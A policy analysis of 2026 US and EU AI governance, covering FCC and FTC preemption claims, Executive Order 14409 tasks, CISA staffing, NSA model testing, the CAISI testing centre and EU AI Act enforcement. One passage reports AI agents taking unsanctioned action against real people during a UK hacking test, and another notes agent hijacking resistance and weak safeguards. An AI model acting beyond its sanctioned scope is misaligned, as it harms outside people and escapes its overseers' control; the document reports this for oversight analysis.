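An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the FCC's come mainly from the Communications Act of 1934. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that nothing in the Act appears relevant to AI and that the commission had never claimed authority over AI. The group suspects that the administration chose the FCC because no other federal agency has both the power to preempt state laws and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026)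 likewise argued in filings to the FCC that Congress had not given the commission jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia made a similar case. In their filing, published by the California Attorney General, they pointed out that AI covers everything from film recommendations to medical diagnostics, so a power to preempt all state rules on AI would reach far beyond communications. The state laws at issue cover matters such as AI-assisted rent setting and consumer scams. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*, the attorneys general said none of them was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks".

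Court rulings also support the objectors. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. The FCC had given up most of its authority over broadband, and the court held that it could not preempt state regulation where it lacked the power to regulate. The objection is even stronger for AI models, over which the FCC never had any such authority.

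The industry's reply relies on section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit, or effectively prohibit, a company from providing telecommunications service. Industry filings urged the FCC to interpret the section as letting it preempt state AI requirements that could interfere with such services, PYMNTS reported. FCC chair Brendan Carr had said in September 2025 that the commission may have the authority to block some state AI laws, though experts told Route Fifty they doubted it (*FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, 2025).

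The section 253 argument might work against a narrow class of laws. If a state restricted the software a phone company uses to route calls so severely that the company could not run the service, the FCC would have a reasonable case. A law on AI in hiring or on chatbot safety would rarely have that effect. Even a successful case would only remove the state law, without giving the FCC power to demand reports from a model developer that provides no telecommunications service. The commission would still need another source of authority for a disclosure standard.

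The FCC can still perform the duty as worded, because the order only requires it to start a proceeding "to determine whether" to adopt a standard. It would comply even if it held the proceeding and concluded that it has no power to act. FedScoop quoted Carr as promising to open the proceeding and saying he was "open-minded on where that goes".

The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in September 2025, in an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks, and the filings described above respond to that inquiry. The deadline for the new proceeding is 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation of state laws. Commerce had not published the evaluation by late June 2026, so the 90 days had not started.

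### The FTC's late proposal

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can already act against an AI company that deceives its customers. Executive Order 14365 gave the agency until March 11 to issue a policy statement explaining how the ban applies to AI models, including when the ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

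On July 1, sixteen weeks late, the commission issued a draft and invited comments until July 31. The draft does not appear to have become final policy. It describes how a company might deceive consumers by steering its model's answers toward undisclosed ideological goals. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's law as appearing to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Colorado had already revised the law by then.

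The FTC has a good claim to police deception but a much weaker one to displace state laws. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expected the commission to try to displace them but warned that its power to do so was limited. Jung, who also wrote the WLF commentary, works for TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, so the objection does not come only from defenders of the state laws. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the draft, argued that the established forms of implied preemption fit poorly with the FTC Act.

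It also suggested that the FTC might mean only that a company altering its model's answers to satisfy a state law could still be liable under federal law if the result deceived customers. That guidance would be useful and would not require the FTC to override state law.

The FTC's delay probably had little to do with staff numbers. The order required a consumer protection agency to explain how its statute overrides certain state laws, but it is doubtful that the statute does. More lawyers could have produced the policy statement sooner, but such a statement cannot give the commission a preemption power that Congress withheld.

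### Which of the June 2026 deadlines did agencies meet?

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gave agencies more technical tasks. Some were ordinary government security work, and others concerned developers' models.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline | Power available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of War | July 2 | Existing control over government systems | Hard to judge, as the order set no measurable result |
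| Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to security tools | CISA | July 2 | Can bind civilian federal agencies; can only offer help to states and companies | Unclear |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 | None over companies, which join voluntarily | Launch announced July 14 |
| Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | OMB | July 2 | Oversight of agency spending | Unclear |
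| Expand routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Influence over federal hiring rules | Unclear |
| Build a classified test of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Can design a test but cannot make developers submit models | Unconfirmed |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Depends on developers' consent | Finished on time, according to the White House; unpublished |
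| Prioritize prosecution of hacking that uses AI | Justice Department | None | Existing criminal law | Ongoing |

Two results have public dates. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) dates the clearinghouse announcement to July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritizing reports, so the Treasury may have formed it some days earlier. The evidence for when the framework was finished is an unnamed White House official's remark that it "was complete by the deadline", reported on August 3 in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

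The government had far fewer specialists than it wanted. The administration had launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technical talent, but the programme had only ten employees on board by late May, Defense One (2026) reported. Under the new order, the personnel agency had to expand the programme's hiring routes in the same 60 days that other agencies had to build the hacking test, so anyone hired through those routes could hardly have arrived in time to help.

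### A clearinghouse led by the Treasury

The order made the Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and others. Gold Eagle is supposed to reduce duplicate scanning for software flaws, confirm which reported flaws are real, and help get the most serious ones repaired. This work requires expertise, analysts and the trust of people who find and fix flaws, but it does not strictly require power over companies, since many will cooperate if the service is useful.

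One month after the launch, specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the Treasury had these. Choosing the Treasury made some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that coordinating repairs was not the Treasury's mission and that it lacked the relationships it needed. Researchers and software vendors had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, and had working relationships with CISA.

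Reports to Gold Eagle go through a system that the Carnegie Mellon group runs. Moussouris warned that the group could not afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for review. The White House announced that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which supports the Congressional Research Service's concern about how the Treasury would pay for it.

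Some of the critics have a stake in the outcome. Alex Stamos, who saw no need for the government to step in, is security chief at a company that sells AI coding security, and Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, has launched its own vulnerability project. Lorenc also saw an important role for the government in telling people about flaws and how to respond, and Moussouris thought a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable. The critics were mostly predicting problems that a month-old programme had not had time to show, so the evidence supports a serious risk of too little capacity but does not show that the programme has failed.

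The clearinghouse also has limited access to information. People outside it will keep scanning whatever software they choose and reporting flaws directly to its maintainers. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, did not name the participating AI developers when the White House announced the group, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Companies may become more reluctant to share information if their legal position worsens, and the core legal protections for such sharing were authorized only until September 30, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

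### CISA's loss of staff

Stamos's main objection was that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. But CISA had lost much of its ability to do that job. *Fears Mount That US Federal Cybersecurity Is Stagnating* reported that about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the staff, had left because of the Trump administration's cuts, and linked the cuts to the administration's anger over the agency's work on election security. According to Stamos, the administration also ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

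In a November 2025 memo to staff, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, wrote that the loss of personnel had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives" and that about 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant. This is unusually good evidence of a capacity problem, because it comes from the agency's head and compares its staff with the number it was meant to have. CISA planned to rebuild in 2026. But in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the administration had proposed cutting the agency's funding by nearly $500 million and eliminating roughly 1,000 positions, which would have made much of the loss permanent.

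Seven months after the memo, Executive Order 14409 gave CISA more duties. It had to issue directives to civilian agencies and make security tools easier to get for state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also had to advise the Treasury on the clearinghouse and help design the hacking test and the access framework. CISA's legal powers suited the work with federal agencies well. Its staff shortage probably mattered more for the hospitals and utilities, which it can help only by persuading them and spending time with them.

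The public evidence does not show that CISA failed to perform any particular task in the order. In an August 14 fact sheet, CISA said it was helping to run Gold Eagle. But the White House seems to have relied on it less as the year went on. In October, Geller found in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. A month later, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that experts were concerned the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

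CISA is the clearest example in the three orders of a body short of staff. Changed priorities caused the mismatch between its duties and its capacity, since the administration that gave CISA the new tasks had also made the cuts.

### Was the NSA a good choice?

The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems, and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which AI models are "covered frontier models", meaning those with hacking abilities advanced enough for the government to seek early access. The director must consult CISA and several White House officials but is solely responsible for the decision.

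The NSA is a strong choice for measuring hacking ability. Its staff know how real intrusions work and can judge whether a model's output would help a skilled attacker or only impress a novice. They can also compare a model with secret techniques that a civilian tester may not know about. Secrecy also helps because developers could train for a published test, and hostile governments could learn from it which abilities worried American officials. NIST, which houses the government's civilian testing centre (then called CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), had only a consulting role.

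The framework is voluntary, so the NSA has no guaranteed access. So far the largest companies seem willing to cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at an August meeting with the White House agreed to the arrangement. Developers would find it harder to cooperate if doing so meant delaying a valuable release or revealing an embarrassing weakness.

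A second concern is that the NSA has its own uses for these models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use a model that it also has to assess, especially one that finds unknown software flaws, because the agency breaks into foreign systems. These two roles could conflict in the way Porter and colleagues warn about. No public evidence suggests that the NSA's interest in using a model has affected an assessment.

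The NSA has the expertise to test AI models, but the public has little way to judge how well it does so because the White House chose not to publish the framework. The order required a classified test but, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted, it did not require officials to keep the framework secret. According to Fortune, the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get them early. A smaller developer may not know whether its next model is covered, and Congress cannot easily compare what the NSA does with what companies agreed to.

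### Compulsory powers outside the order

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that the order creates no mandatory licence, but it does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude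 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

BIS, the bureau that had tried to collect reports under Biden's order, administers the export rules behind the letter. It is uncertain how those rules apply to AI services. One question, raised in an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is whether a company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. If it does not, much of the legal basis for cutting off foreign users could disappear. But Anthropic complied within hours, and the restriction ended before any court could rule on it.

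The government therefore had a compulsory power in export controls, but could not use it to carry out the tasks the order assigned. Export controls let Commerce restrict who receives a model, whereas the NSA, CISA and the Treasury needed to examine models before release. The threat of another letter may still give developers a reason to cooperate with the formally voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance.

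## Can a standards institute act as the government's AI safety tester?

Executive Order 14409 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only a consulting role in testing models' hacking abilities, although NIST has housed the government's civilian AI testing centre since 2023. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and specialises in measurement science, the study of how to measure things accurately and consistently across laboratories. It also helps industries write technical standards, which are usually voluntary. A NIST report on AI standards calls this a "private sector-led approach".

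NIST has tested commercial software for years without regulating it. Developers of face recognition software voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the results under the developers' names. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST could not order developers to fix their algorithms, but buyers could read the results, which gave developers with poor scores a commercial reason to improve.

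### What a safety tester needs

Frontier models can be dangerous to test, unlike the face recognition algorithms that NIST tests, which do no harm in the laboratory when they fail. A safety tester also needs access to a model before release, because testing it later may be of little use. Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that people who run such a model on their own machines can also get around its safeguards.

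A government AI tester also needs secure facilities. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the institute changed its test procedures afterwards. Tests that use secret intelligence need even more protection, including staff with security clearances.

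The staff must know about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as test design, which is NIST's strength. A benchmark's makers might claim that it measures mathematical reasoning, when it records how many maths problems a model answers correctly. NIST treats this gap as a problem of "construct validity", meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The same problem arises in safety testing, where a model that fails to break into a practice network may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools.

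Finally, someone must be able to act on a bad result by delaying the release, ordering a repair or restricting who gets the model. NIST has no such power over AI developers, but the tester does not need it if it can pass its findings to an agency that has it.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Congress has never established it by statute, so each administration has been free to rename it and rewrite its mission. Its list of duties has grown along the way:

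- As the AI Safety Institute, it had to test advanced models with developers' consent and write guidance on testing. In November 2024 it also began to lead a taskforce on national security risks. The members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, include experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA.
- In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main contact in government for testing. It also had to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan then gave NIST, including CAISI, the job of working with industry to prepare for AI failures, as Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*,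 explain. By May 2026 CAISI had also agreed to help evaluate AI tools for federal purchasing, NIST announced.
- By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. This change seems to have affected only the vocabulary. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are essentially those of June 2025.

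None of these duties requires the centre to approve or block a model. It makes voluntary agreements, leads unclassified evaluations and helps with voluntary standards, so on paper it has enough authority for its job. It would lack the authority it needs only if Congress or the president expected it to keep dangerous models off the market.

However, two of the centre's duties conflict. It promotes American AI abroad and also looks for dangerous weaknesses in it. An unfavourable report on an American model could help the foreign regulators whose rules the centre is supposed to oppose. Porter and colleagues say a fair assignment of duties should avoid this kind of conflict.

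### Is $10 million enough?

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the full $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Borrowed staff add somewhat to what the centre can do with that money. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to join as guest researchers, and other agencies contribute expertise through the taskforce.

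In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both. He acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported.

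The centre's shortage is harder to measure than CISA's because CAISSI has no public staffing target. Its budget looks very small for its range of duties, but nobody has published an estimate of each duty's cost.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to the company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

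Meanwhile, the White House was gaining control. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed another outlet's report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the pair. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how much formal control has shifted.

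### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the story, named Cairncross as one of those officials. Officials were worried at the time that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally.

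Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out might help a criminal choose which model to use. But a tester can leave out its methods and still publish a general finding. In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart jointly published results from their tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

The Associated Press says Congress asked about the missing reports in August, but at least one senator had raised the matter earlier. In a June 26 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

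The halt was only partial. On July 17 NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model. In early December, NIST's AI news list showed no newer model assessments. It did include new CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. The centre is still explaining how to test models, but it seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models.

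Both assessments that appeared after the June directive concerned Chinese models. Officials may have wanted to protect American companies from bad publicity, or they may have seen less security risk in publishing these reports, because anyone can already download an open-weight model and look for its weaknesses. The published record does not show which explanation is right.

Officials above the centre decided to stop the reports, which makes this a case of changed priorities. Lack of money does not explain the halt, since the centre had published reports on the same budget, and neither does lack of legal power over developers, since a body needs no such power to publish a report. The decision matters a great deal for a standards institute because, when NIST tested face recognition software, its findings gained influence through publication.

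### What the centre has achieved

Developers have been willing to work with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let the government test models before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It had published only a small fraction of them, so even before June outsiders could judge little of its work.

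The GLM-5.2 assessment shows what the centre can do. Z.ai released the model on June 16, and CAISI finished testing it on July 8. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and at hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it appeared to resist hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

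A company choosing a model could use these findings even though CAISI has no power over Z.ai. But the findings came too late to affect the release, and no American agency could have recalled the model.

The centre has also worked on test methods. In early 2026 it sought comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Such guides are voluntary and may help private testers as much as the government.

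On July 27, NIST unveiled AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This appears to be the "sequestered testbed" that NIST attributes to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISSI. Developers cannot see sequestered data, so they cannot train a model to pass the test. The platform is close to NIST's traditional work and could make scores more trustworthy, but it does not give the government earlier access to models.

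### What more money buys in the United Kingdom

The American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. Like the American centre, the UK institute is not a regulator and works with developers by agreement, so comparing the two helps to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of authority.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
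|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Access to unreleased models | With developers' agreement | With developers' agreement |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Public findings on American models since June 2026 | None on NIST's news list | Yes, including the August incident report |

The UK institute, UK AISI, has tested frontier models since November 2023, the month Commerce created the American institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from two years of tests. UK AISI reported that it has also arranged to share data with Google DeepMind and study ways of monitoring models' written reasoning, and that it has worked more closely with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the British government.

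If Congress gave CAISSI as much money as the UK institute has, CAISSI could hire more specialists, build safer test facilities and examine more models at once. But it would still depend on developers for access, could not stop a release, and could not resume its public reports unless the White House allowed it. If Congress instead gave CAISSI the power to block models but left its budget at $10 million, it might have to base decisions worth billions of dollars to a developer on hurried tests.

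The comparison is imperfect because the two governments may count different costs in their budgets, and some American testing takes place at the NSA and other agencies whose spending is secret. The UK institute's larger output also reflects its greater freedom to publish, not only its funding.

### Does a tester need power over developers?

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that developers cooperate because NIST does not regulate them. A company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model and discuss its faults frankly if its testers cannot fine the company or delay the launch. Budd wrote that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for leading developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a case for working with both governments.

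The agreements with five large developers support this argument, but companies have other reasons to cooperate. Government testing can reassure customers, and friendly relations with a weak tester may help a company avoid a stronger one. Companies may also cooperate because they fear being compelled to, especially since Commerce restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Critics worry that officials or companies can ignore the centre's findings because it cannot make anyone act on them. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed its focus on security but said lawmakers had to give it "sufficient resources and authority". No developer is publicly known to have dismissed a serious warning from CAISI, but the centre does not publish most of its findings, so outsiders would probably not hear of such a case.

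People also disagree about whether the centre should be close to the White House. Some told the Associated Press that closeness could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also speed decisions, since the centre could quickly bring a worrying result to officials who can act. Critics fear that the White House could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have already undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

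The evidence so far supports the critics on secrecy. Cairncross, who helped to halt CAISI's reports, also runs the office that later declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The office had agreed to produce them for a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No published evidence shows that officials have changed a test result, and it is too early to tell whether the new reporting lines will bring in more money.

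Congress could strengthen the centre without making it a regulator, much as it did for NIST in building safety. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST investigators enter the site of a building disaster and subpoena evidence. They publish their findings and recommend changes, but state and local governments decide what goes into building codes. A comparable law for AI could guarantee access to models and require public summaries, while leaving another agency to decide whether to restrict a release. Developers might be less candid with a tester that could subpoena them, but they could no longer refuse a test.

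## Were the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act in place and equipped?

The European Union gave its AI Office the legal powers that the American testing centre lacks. The office can require a developer to hand over documents or provide access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act, and national authorities enforce much of the rest. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline for appointing these authorities, only nine of the 27 member countries had appointed both required kinds.

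### Who enforces which rules?

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system is a product or service that uses AI, such as a program that ranks job applicants. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce the rules on most systems.

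Every country must appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The *market surveillance authority* checks AI systems that are already on the market. It can demand documents, evaluate systems, order corrections and impose fines, and it takes complaints from the public. The *notifying authority* approves and monitors the organisations that certify certain high-risk systems before those systems go on sale. A country with several market surveillance authorities must also name a single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries.

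The European Data Protection Supervisor, which already polices how EU institutions handle personal data, now supervises their use of AI and can fine them. Article 77 lets existing national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, see documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems.

A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus expanded the AI Office's share of the work to include systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*).

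Article 70 requires governments to give their market surveillance and notifying authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. The authorities must be independent and impartial, and they must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate. But the article sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so it would be hard to prove that a government with only two inspectors had broken it.

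### How many countries appointed their authorities?

Countries had until August 2, 2025 to appoint both authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, or had announced a choice but not put it into law.

By March 2026 the European Commission's public list had single points of contact for eight of the 27 EU countries, according to Marcelin. The web page that carries the list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of those eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

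The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, keeps a more detailed tracker. It found that nine countries had appointed both authorities as of June 17, 2026. Twelve more had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither.

The lists of eight and nine countries have only five in common: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The Commission's list that spring left out Denmark and Finland, whose laws had already taken effect, as well as Hungary and Malta. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) attributes such gaps to the time it takes for national decisions to reach the Commission's databases. This delay cannot explain why the Commission listed Latvia without any mark, even though the institute found only a ministry report suggesting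 which bodies should do the work.

No exact count of the countries that had appointed authorities by late 2026 seems to be public. The closest available source is Brinsa's description of the Commission's list as updated on September 7, which still showed several countries with no authority and a larger number awaiting final approval. National representatives were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities on November 18, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Some countries were therefore probably more than fifteen months late in appointing theirs.

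Other counts are higher because they count bodies instead of countries, or include bodies that governments have only proposed. Cabas Arráiz's database, published on September 1, has 72 bodies in 30 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where the Act did not yet apply. It lists Austria and Belgium as having chosen a central authority. Unless both did so over the summer, the database includes expected authorities as if they were in place. The tracker kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists official appointments separately from those in draft laws and announcements.

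The largest count of authorities, around 2,000, comes from the law firm CMS. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* also says that every country met the 2025 deadline, but the Commission's own list of contacts contradicts this. The 2,000 appear to come from Commission lists, arranged by country and sector, of the regulators that check ordinary products. The 38 product categories CMS counts include toys, lifts and medical devices, which fall under the AI Act when they contain AI, but also crystal glass and tobacco, which are not on the Act's list of regulated products. The total includes a Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which may have checked products for years without being asked to examine an AI system.

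Most of the twelve partly settled countries had chosen a body and were waiting for a parliament or government to confirm it. A government's delay in confirming a body does not show that the body would be unable to do the work.

The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority. It has said that it pressed countries to implement the Act on time, and that it has brought cases over late implementation of other digital laws, such as those on cybersecurity. But it can be slow to act. On November 19, 2026, it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name all their authorities under the Deforestation Regulation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline had passed almost three years earlier, in December 2023. A similar wait under the AI Act would mean no cases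 until mid-2028, about six months after the postponed rules for many high-risk systems take effect.

### Italy, Ireland and Germany

The Act lets governments decide how to organise enforcement. Italy gave most of the work to one agency, Ireland spread it across many, and Germany had chosen its main authority but not yet passed the law that would give it its powers.

| | Italy | Ireland | Germany |
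|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position in June 2026 | Law in force since October 2025 | Regulations made in 2025 | Cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026; parliament had not passed it |
| Market surveillance | National Cybersecurity Agency, with separate supervisors for finance | Fifteen existing bodies | Federal Network Agency, with other regulators in their own sectors (planned) |
| Notifying authority | Agency for Digital Italy | Two ministers, the health products regulator and the communications regulator | Federal Network Agency (planned) |
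| Fundamental rights bodies | 5 | 9 | 20 |

Italy was the first EU country to pass a national law implementing the Act. Its cybersecurity agency can build one team of AI specialists to cover many kinds of system. However, the agency's expertise is in protecting networks, and much of the Act concerns matters such as hiring, education and credit. The agency also answers to the prime minister, so it may struggle to show the independence that Article 70 requires when it investigates a system used by a government ministry.

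The Italian law requires public bodies to implement nearly all of it with their existing staff and money. The cybersecurity agency could still comply with Article 70 if it had staff to spare. Otherwise, it would have to take people from other security work or leave some of its AI duties undone.

Ireland's regulators, by contrast, already know their sectors, and CMS argues that supervising banks properly now requires supervising the AI they use. But each of the fifteen regulators needs its own AI expertise. If each hired two specialists, Ireland would need thirty, and would compete for them with the technology companies that have their European headquarters in Dublin. A shared team could be much smaller. The government planned to open a National AI Office by August 2, 2026 to coordinate the work, and the office could provide such a team if it had the budget.

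Germany's Federal Network Agency already regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, so it has long experience of inspecting companies. In June it still lacked the authority to enforce the AI Act, because both chambers of parliament still had to deal with the draft law. Austria had set up an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator to help with the Act, but it also had not given any body the power to enforce it.

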